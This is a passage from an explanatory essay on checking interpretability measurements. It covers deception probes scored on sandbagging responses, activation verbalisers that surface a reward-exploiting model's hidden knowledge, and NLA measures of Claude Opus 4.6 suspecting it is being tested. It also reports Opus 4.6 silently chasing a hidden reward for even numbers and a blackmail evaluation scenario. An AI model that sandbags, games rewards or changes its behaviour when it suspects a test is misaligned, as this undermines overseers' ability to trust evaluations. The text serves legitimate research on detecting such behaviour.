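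A researcher can run the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is only as accurate as the reliabilities she puts in. Hedge and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.52 between two laboratory tests of impulse control, and the correction raised it to 0.90. They present such figures as illustrations, not as a basis for inference. Noise also occasionally produces a spuriously high correlation. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will overstate the effect, even though noise lowers the typical correlation.

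The same reasoning helps with comparisons between directions. Said and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.338 between directions learned from native Hausa or Yoruba text and from human translations of English text, which looks like evidence of two different directions. But suppose each direction has an agreement of 0.3 between halves. Directions learned from all the data are less noisy than those from halves, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates their reliability as

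$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

Even if the two true directions were identical, the expected cosine would then be only 0.46. This figure assumes that the errors are independent, which is often not the case. When the researchers translated native texts into English and back, the resulting directions agreed with the original ones more closely than the formula predicts in all fifteen comparisons. Both sets of texts came from the same sentences, so the directions probably shared some of their errors.

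### One edit, two ways of averaging tokens

A deception-probe study posted online in 2026 shows that results can depend heavily on which tokens a researcher averages. Its author had earlier trained linear probes on responses in which an AI plays a deceptive or honest role, then tested them on sandbagging responses. The five small models read these responses but didn't write them; the texts came from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the probes consistently ranked honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagging ones.

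The author suspected that the format of the responses was affecting the probe's score. The role-playing responses are free-flowing dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers in a rigid layout with special tags. To test this, the author rewrote each sandbagging response as a fixed sentence along the lines of "after considering the question, my answer is X", keeping the selected answer and the label the same. In exploratory runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, removing only the tags made no meaningful difference. The fixed sentence raised the score on Llama but barely changed it on Gemma, and the effect on Llama depended on which tokens the probe averaged.

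The author then stopped changing the procedure and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to design the follow-up. One probe used the average activation over the whole response and another used only the last four tokens. The author trained each probe on 287 role-playing examples and used it to score the same 912 sandbagging and honest responses.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
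|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit therefore moved the score in opposite directions under the two averaging rules. The gap between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The author later corrected code that had formatted some training responses wrongly, and the gap became 0.395. A researcher using only the first averaging rule might have concluded that format caused much of the reversal, while one using only the second would have seen the reversal appear after the format was standardised.

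The author doesn't attribute the result to layout alone, because the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that led to a response being labelled as sandbagging and always puts the answer near the end. Each averaging rule had its own probe, so comparing the rules changes the fitted direction as well as the tokens. Averaging only the last four tokens doesn't restrict the probe to the answer, because those activations can still carry information about the question and instructions.

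The confirmation covers only one model, which is from the same family as one of the exploratory models and had already been used in the earlier transfer study. The interval treats both probes as fixed, so it doesn't include variation from retraining them on other examples or with another seed. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946, and the study doesn't establish whether the probes use that information. The pattern did appear within each dataset, but one contained only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones. The study also doesn't replicate Apollo's detector, which averages tokens differently and, in its released settings, excludes the earlier reasoning from scoring.

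The experiment doesn't support the idea that these probes detect deceptive intent, since both scored below 0.5 with the fixed sentence. But it also doesn't show that the activations lack such a signal, because it tested only directions derived from role-playing data.

### From one dataset to another

Other probes transfer well to some datasets and not to others. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They saved the activation at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and then marked the answer. Their probe is the average activation for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong. They fitted it on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison,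 they trained a text-only classifier on embeddings of the same questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
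| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA alone, the text-only classifier matches or beats the probe for most models. The probe outperforms the classifier when the questions change, which suggests the classifier had learned more about TriviaQA than about the model's knowledge. On GSM8K, neither method does much better than chance.

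A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K. The probe needed only 2,560 examples to match the version fitted on all 48,540, and its GSM8K score stayed near chance regardless of how many examples it had. Probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so the activations hold some relevant information that the TriviaQA direction misses. The TriviaQA direction also works for sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". A division between questions a model can answer at once and problems that need several steps therefore fits the scores better than the division Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe, between factual and arithmetic correctness. When the model has just read a word problem, it hasn't yet done the steps that will decide whether it succeeds.

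The results are also evidence against a single direction for correctness. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles, apart from a few cases such as cities and notable people, and the researchers suspect that some capture cues specific to the dataset they were learned from. The TriviaQA direction may track confidence instead, because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" were at its negative extreme.

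How well a probe transfers to new datasets can vary between models, even when the models are tested on the same datasets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted a correctness probe on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two without refitting. For Llama, the probes beat a constant guess by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. For Gemma and Qwen, the probes did worse on average than a constant guess on the other datasets.

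A change of sign needs a different explanation from a fall to chance, because a probe with an AUROC near 0 still separates the two classes, but in reverse. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would behave like this, because it would give a high score both to "Paris is in France", which is true, and to "Paris is not in France", which is false.

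Wording alone can also cause a reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained text-only classifiers on one truth dataset and applied them unchanged to another. Some scored well below chance because cues that marked true statements in the first dataset marked false ones in the second. Transfer tests therefore need a text-only baseline as much as single-dataset tests do.

Even if a probe trained on one domain fails on another, the two may still share a direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each of them.

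### Layers and checkpoints

The results on negated statements also show that the score on the original data is a poor guide to the best layer. Layer 4 scored nearly perfectly on that data, but the direction worked for both original and negated statements only in the middle layers.

A verbaliser has the same problem because its builders usually train it on one layer. With the reward-exploiting Claude Haiku 3.5, the NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the hidden concept, but those trained two thirds of the way through did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the earlier-layer NLA at the token that opens the model's reply, for nine prompts ranging from a question about hidden goals to a request for an omelette recipe. This NLA sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws of reward models.

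Two separately trained NLAs can differ for reasons unrelated to the target model, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence about its layers. But the earlier work that guided the choice of layer used a different method and also found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers, so the target model probably represents the concept differently at the two depths. The NLA's training adds some uncertainty, because mentions of the concept generally rose but had a spike about halfway through that the researchers don't understand. If they had read only one checkpoint near the spike, they would have overestimated how readily the tool reports the concept.

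Further training of the target model can also change a signal. In Carmichael's study of prediction errors, the signal faded in one Pythia model during training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models, which have had further training as assistants. A team that tests a signal on a base model should therefore test it again on the version it plans to audit.

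### Variation that the hypothesis predicts

Some signals should change with the token examined. If a model plans its rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the plan needn't be present at earlier tokens, so finding it at the line break but not before it in the "rabbit" example would fit the hypothesis. The signal should still appear with a new seed, appear at the line break in other couplets, and change when the first line calls for a different rhyme. The hypothesis would not explain a signal that appeared at a different token in every couplet.

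The layer can also matter in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited text. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its rhyme, but Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse" when they used an NLA from the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

The position of a signal can also help to decide between hypotheses. In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its code execution tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A plan to deceive should have left traces earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

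That argument works only if the NLA can detect a plan at the earlier tokens, which is uncertain. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the NLA's text for neighbouring tokens contained no such suspicion. The same researchers found that claims about the input text are more likely to be true when they recur at several tokens. A claim that appears only once therefore needs more support from other evidence, even when the hypothesis predicts a single appearance.

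Researchers should write down which changes ought to affect the signal before testing them, because anyone can invent a reason for a variation after seeing it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this for probes that detect unanswerable questions. Before the first transfer run, the researchers decided to treat the signals as separate if the average score across datasets was 0.65 or less, or fell by at least 0.20. Four of six models met that standard. The researchers kept the record themselves and amended one rule before the run it applied to.

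Despite the overall verdict, the signal was stable between some pairs of datasets. Probes transferred between two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems with scores of 0.77 to 0.97, in both directions and in all six models. Probes also transferred between two sets of questions whose answers were missing from a given passage. But probes trained on questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, despite scoring about 0.995 on their own question set. These results are evidence against one general signal for "this can't be answered", but they support narrower signals for particular reasons a question has no answer.

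## How can a signal be checked when the true internal state cannot be observed?

Researchers could score the probes for unanswerable questions because they knew which questions had no answer. Nobody has such a label for whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes that a conversation is a test. Researchers can still check a measurement of that belief in two ways. They can change the conditions in a way that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and see whether the measurement moves in the expected direction. Or they can change the activation itself and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the activation represents that belief.

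### Predicting which way the measurement should move

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLA detects evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 by changing the conditions. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated NLA text for each token, and had a language model judge whether that text referred to being tested. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the judge flagged at least one of the 50 texts. Two of the researchers graded 186 NLA texts by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. A separate judge checked whether the model expressed awareness in its own words.

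They first compared evaluations with real use, where the model should be less likely to suspect a test. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which they treat as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% or 7% is not clearly above it.

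In the second test, they steered the model instead of changing the prompts. They computed the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt, then added this difference at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. This raised measured awareness on all six, and subtracting the difference lowered it on all six, including two knowledge tests on which the model never mentioned being tested.

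Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise, and an evaluation that started near zero had no room to fall.

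Each result has an explanation that doesn't involve the model's beliefs. Devbunova's experiments showed that evaluations and real conversations differ in format, and the rewriting removed some of the evaluations' format. The NLA may therefore have described only the format, and some of the text counted as showing awareness did little more than name a benchmark's format. Format can't explain the steering result, because the prompts stayed the same. But if the NLA read activations that still contained the added vector, it may have described only that vector.

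Using several manipulations helps because neither of these explanations accounts for all the results. However, a third one might. The NLA may detect that testing is a topic in the activations, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Both of the flagged coding transcripts fit this explanation, since they were conversations about designing evaluations. A researcher could check it using conversations where testing is the topic but the model has little reason to suspect a test, such as when a user wants help writing a benchmark. If the measure tracks the model's belief, it should stay low in these conversations.

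In the blackmail evaluation, a simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned suspecting a test, but the NLA text referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is some evidence of a belief, and better evidence than the name of a benchmark, because it expresses a judgement about the situation.

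Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure is directional. They have not shown that it is calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of a test at 20%. The score also depends on how many tokens they read. If the judge flagged each token independently with probability $q$, the share of transcripts flagged after $n$ tokens would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, reading 10 tokens would flag 5% of transcripts, reading 50 would flag 22% and reading 100 would flag 39%, with no change in the model. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the awareness the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the short passages that expressed it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing conditions but do not show how strongly the model believes anything.

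### Steering, ablation and patching

A measurement can change as it should even if the model doesn't use what the NLA describes. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation, with a number $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

If $v$ represents "this is a test", steering with it should make the model act more as it does in tests.

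Ablation removes a direction. If $v$ has length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h \rightarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Ablating a direction should weaken any behaviour that depends on it. However, other parts of the model that are normally inactive can take over, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

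Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one activation. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", putting the saved activation in place of the model's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the patched part of the model matters for recalling where landmarks are. She can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

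$$h_B \rightarrow h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ the one from the Colosseum run.

Steering needs a control because any large change to a model's activations can disrupt its computation. Suppose a model always answers with an even number and steering makes half its answers odd. The vector may have changed the representation it was meant to change, or it may have disrupted the computation so that the model outputs numbers at random. The usual control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector produces as many odd answers, the effect isn't due to the content of the original vector.

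A random vector is a weak control, however. It will be almost at right angles to any given direction the model uses, so it may have less effect than a vector for almost any real concept. Steering with a meaningful but irrelevant vector, such as one for the weather, is a stricter test of whether the vector's specific content matters.

### Editing what the NLA wrote

The change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet came from a steering experiment that added a vector built from the edit to the NLA's text. Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

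This is evidence that the activation at the line break affects the ending, but weaker evidence that the edit changed a plan to rhyme. The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the vector may just have made those words more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge for "mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the steered model abandoned the couplet's rhyme. A new rhyme that appeared nowhere in the edited text would have been stronger evidence of a changed plan.

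Their second edit avoids the problem of planted words. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA text did refer to even numbers being rewarded.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text for the last character of the formula's closing tag. They built a vector from the edit, averaged it over five NLA texts and added it at that one token. They repeated this ten times with new NLA texts. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was a number. The edit mentioned a penalty, but the output changed from even to odd, so a boost to the edited words can't explain the result. The researchers take this as evidence that the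 NLA had captured a belief that comes before the choice of number.

The behaviour is fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 answers with an even number depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the promised reward and even numerical differences between runs. The experiment also appears not to replicate on the public API, which outsiders use to access the model. The researchers suggest that their toy setting doesn't produce robust behaviour. Their comparison with a random vector still stands, but the model may have been so close to the boundary between odd and even that a modest push could change its answer. Replacing "reward" with a synonym such as "bonus" would be a useful extra control, since the answers should stay even.

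Neither edit fully tests whether the original description was true. The second model turns text into activations, and researchers have trained similar models to produce steering vectors directly from written instructions. A vector for "penalty" might therefore work even if the original activation had contained nothing about rewards. One control would be to make the same edit to NLA text from an unrelated prompt and add the resulting vector at the same token. If that vector worked equally well, the original edits would show that the second model can produce useful vectors, but not that the NLA had decoded the reward from the activation.

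### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can have the predicted effect through a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third unit does all the work. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always zero.

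For an input of 2, the units hold $(2, 0, 2)$. If a researcher patches in the value from a run with input 6, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second units, the units become $(4, 2, 2)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$. The patch produces this output by using a difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, to switch on the second unit, which is normally dormant. But this is exactly the effect she would expect if the network stored its input along that direction.

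Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives milk to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Patching one direction inside a middle layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect by itself, so most of the original reduction came from combining it with the rest of the direction.

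A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and the effect was still 127.5% after the corresponding removal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even this validated direction had a larger effect than patching the entire residual stream at the same place, which gave 123.6%. A direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is therefore suspicious but not necessarily an illusion.

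Researchers disagree about how much these illusions matter. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. The toy network partly supports this, because the labels "ignored" and "dormant" depend on the axes used to describe its hidden units. If the axes are rotated, the illusory direction can become the one the network uses. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but respond that in a real model the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

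The NLA edits are less exposed to this problem because they act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely, and because their vectors, unlike the MLP direction, weren't trained to change the output. But a push half as long as the activation may take the model well outside its usual range. Opus 4.6 also kept its original rhyme when the NLA researchers replaced the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens or may have been rebuilt badly. The stronger push may also have worked through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

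### Reports that bypass the state

Many experiments intervene on a model and look for the effect in what it reports about itself. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention changes an internal state and the model reports that state correctly, but the intervention caused the report directly. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". The model would then keep saying this even if it stopped seeking risks.

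*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a setting where the true state is known. The researchers fine-tuned language models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated highly with the neuron's natural activity. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports no longer did better than chance for neurons in late layers at words before the end of the text.

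The models had evidently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that usually accompanies it. This makes sense for late layers, because few layers remain through which the neuron's value could reach the report. For some early-layer neurons close to the question, the correlation was as high as 0.86 even with overwritten values. When Tang and colleagues included overwritten values in training, the models mostly stopped bypassing the neuron, and their reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text.

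A belief is harder to overwrite precisely than a neuron's value. Concept injection, used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), tries to solve this with a question that the injected content doesn't answer. Lindsey asked Claude models about a word, recorded the activation just before the reply and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for a concept such as "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, injected the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

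At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own output.

Morris and Plunkett consider noticing the injection much stronger evidence than naming the concept. A "bread" vector could directly push the model to write about bread, even if the model recognises nothing about its own state. It is harder to see how the same vector could directly cause a statement about injected thoughts.

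The vectors might just make the model say "yes" more often, so Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise. The vectors might also push the model to mention the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to have noticed something would let it do so. He therefore ran a version in which the model could name any concept if it had noticed nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much longer to produce any detections, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

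These controls make a direct route less likely, but they don't show what the model detects. Lindsey suggests the mechanism may be a general anomaly detector. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested that idea on open models, where attempts to reproduce the original finding have had mixed results. The study added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept.

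Llama-3.1-70B detected real injections but also classified some of these prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the text, neither Llama nor Gemma-3-27B could reliably tell it apart from injection. The experiment doesn't show that Claude would fail too. Morris and Plunkett later added a note to their article saying that even the detection question might not avoid bypassing.

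Concept injection therefore gives the least support to the reports a verbaliser needs to make, such as "this activation is about bread", because naming the concept is the step most open to bypassing. Injected vectors also don't occur in training, so success with them may not carry over to states that arise naturally.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary behaviour, Lindsey made a model answer "bread" where the word didn't fit, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the answer as intentional. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the question, didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that the model checks its answer against its earlier activations, since a general push to talk about bread would not explain why the timing matters.

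Researchers can also limit the routes by which an intervention can affect the model's report. A reply to *Introspection or entropy*, a sceptical re-test of concept injection, describes injecting a vector only while the model reads earlier text, then switching it off before the model answers. The vector can then affect the answer only through the activations from that earlier text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) intervenes on components along the route and identifies some that influence whether the model reports an injection and others that influence which position it reports. Tracing the route is harder than comparing reports, but it tests the bypassing objection directly.

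### Signals that the model carries but does not use

A probe may find a signal in the activations even when steering, ablation and patching have no effect on the model's behaviour. That signal may still be worth putting into words, depending on what the reader wants to know.

A signal that the model represents but doesn't use can mislead a researcher who wants to know why the model gave an answer. If a verbaliser mentions the user's nationality beside a strange reply, she may wrongly conclude that the nationality caused it. Evaluation awareness raises the same issue. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would otherwise, the test result is still valid. The NLA measure can't distinguish this case from one in which the model behaves well because it suspects a test. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to use steering to reduce the model's suspicion and see whether it behaves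 worse.

Signals a model does not use matter more to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. The NLA for the reward-exploiting Claude Haiku 3.5 could reveal what the model had learned about reward models even on generic prompts, where that knowledge may not have affected the reply. Likewise, the secret word that probes found in replies to unrelated requests may have been only a trace of fine-tuning, but an auditor would learn from it what the fine-tuning had been about.

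A signal that a model doesn't use now may matter later. Qwen3-8B's activations appear to carry some information about a writer's native language, which is harmless as long as the model keeps answering in English. In early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, similar information seems to have determined the language of the model's replies, probably because of faulty training data. If developers know that a model carries such information, they can anticipate that further training could lead the model to use it.

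It is also hard to show that a model does not use a signal. Ablating the signal may not change the output because another part of the model compensates, and a direction that has no effect on one task may matter on another. If researchers have found no effect, a tool that verbalises the signal should therefore describe it as information available in the activation, not as a reason for what the model did, and name the tasks they tested.

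## Could the verbaliser be answering from the text or from its own knowledge?

Suppose a target model is given a sentence about the United States, and a verbaliser that receives the model's activations correctly names the dollar as the local currency. The activations may have contained only "United States", with the verbaliser adding the currency from its own knowledge, as in the earlier "Mount Everest" example. If so, the researcher has learned what the sentence was about, which she could have read for herself, but nothing about the target model's knowledge.

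A verbaliser can recover nearby input text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Probes have a similar problem when the activations encode a telltale word. The problem is worse for a verbaliser because it can reason about the text it recovers and add facts from its own knowledge.

### How training encourages text inversion

To build an activation oracle, Karvonen and colleagues take a copy of the target model and train it to accept activations as part of its prompt. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first two question marks is a placeholder for one activation. Early in the oracle's own processing, they add the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's activation $h$ at the placeholder, after rescaling $v$ to the same length as $h$:

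$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling lets one oracle take activations of very different magnitudes, such as those from different layers. Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tune the oracle on about a million questions with known answers. About 64,000 concern a system prompt that gave the target model a persona or a rule. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. For the remaining 600,000, the oracle must give the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from.

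Any text can supply questions of this last kind, so producing them takes almost no effort. The oracle can't answer them by copying, because the requested words never overlap with the tokens whose activations it receives. It has to use what those activations contain about the neighbouring text. About 60% of the training examples therefore train the oracle in a skill very close to text inversion.

Karvonen and colleagues knew of the risk, so they supplied only one activation for two thirds of the yes-or-no examples. An oracle that receives activations from the whole sequence can answer many such questions by recovering the text.

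### A benchmark that doesn't need activations

The simplest check is to remove the activations and see whether the score falls. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for Patchscopes and for a verbaliser trained with LatentQA, which has narrower training than an activation oracle. They used six tasks from earlier work on verbalisers, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company that makes a product. The target model and the verbaliser were copies of the same model. For the baseline, they gave a copy with no extra training the original text and the question, but no activations.

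On Llama 3, the trained verbaliser and the baseline both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes had 0.38. On Ministral, which also has eight billion parameters, the baseline had 0.68, the trained verbaliser 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The trained verbaliser for Llama 3 was significantly better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse at naming a food's country of origin. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which favours a model trained to answer briefly, so the better results on the athlete questions are weak evidence of privileged information.

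The baseline shows that these tasks can't distinguish between a verbaliser that reads the target model's knowledge and one that reads only the name of the country or athlete and supplies the rest itself. The verbaliser must still have used the activations, because it never saw the original text and had to get at least the name from them.

Li and colleagues then tested whether activations contain enough of the text for this second route to work. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. An ordinary Llama 3 answered the six kinds of question from the rebuilt text alone. When the rebuilding model had the activations for every token, the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbaliser's. With only one token's activation, the rebuilt text was much less accurate, and this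 method matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

This shows that text inversion would be enough to match the verbaliser's score, but not that the verbaliser works this way. The rebuilt text might also have contained traces of the target model's knowledge. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the rebuilding model only to reproduce the input.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

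To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbaliser, on their biographies. In the first dataset, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted their name. The trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, but it could have guessed the country from the name, and the model without activations was right 36% of the time.

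The second dataset shuffled the attributes between people, which makes such guesses useless. The trained verbaliser's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%, apparently because it was recovering the name and guessing from it. In a further comparison, when the verbaliser read activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

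In the third dataset, PersonaQA-Fantasy, the attributes were invented too. Both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target model had learned the facts. The verbalisers would have had to produce made-up names they had never seen, so they might have failed because they could not put the information into words, even if they used the activations.

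Two further experiments, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, changed which model had learned the invented facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Which model knows the facts | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model only (more possible answers) | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 | not tested |

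The bottom row is the most troubling because the target model knew nothing about these people, yet the scores were about as high as when it did. A verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge should have had no correct answers to give. Some of the correct answers in the last two rows must be lucky guesses, since guessing at random among ten answers is right 10% of the time and always choosing a common answer is right more often. But those guesses also come from the verbaliser, which learned the possible answers in its own training.

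The linear probe has no knowledge of people or countries, so Li and colleagues think its correct answers more probably came from the activations. But its average of 0.25 is no better than the verbalisers' scores and not far above what guessing could achieve. The activations may have contained little about these facts. A model can store someone's favourite drink in its weights and retrieve it only when the question comes up, in which case activations taken when the model reads the person's name wouldn't contain the drink. The verbalisers' failure may therefore reflect missing information as much as a fault in the verbalisers. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, since a correct answer about a fact the target never learned can't have come from the target.

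### The same tokens in a different state

Activation oracles have much broader training, so they might depend less on these shortcuts. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for two Qwen3 models on tasks relevant to safety. About half of the answers in one set of 77 were too vague to check. Others were specific but absurd. For example, while the model was reconsidering a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle described it as thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens.

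Their cleanest test kept the tokens identical and changed the context. They wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version lacked a fact needed for the answer. For example, one version of a swimming-pool problem gave the length and width, and the other gave only the floor area. They picked 54 fragments of the model's reasoning that don't reveal whether anything is missing, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

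| Condition | Problem | Source of the fragment | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | The model's own reasoning | 59% |
| B | Incomplete | The model's own reasoning | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from A into the model's reasoning | 57% |

A and C are the matched comparison because the oracle receives activations for identical tokens in both. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. The higher figure in condition B could come from the wording, since its fragments differ from those in A. The post's summary counts one case in which the oracle identified what was missing, but the detailed results contain none.

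The test assumes that the model represents the missing fact at those fragments. A model that is confused about a swimming pool may not represent its confusion while it reads "No, because it's a", especially when the researchers chose those words for it. Training a probe to distinguish the activations in A from those in C, then testing it on new problems, could show whether the activations contain anything for the oracle to find.

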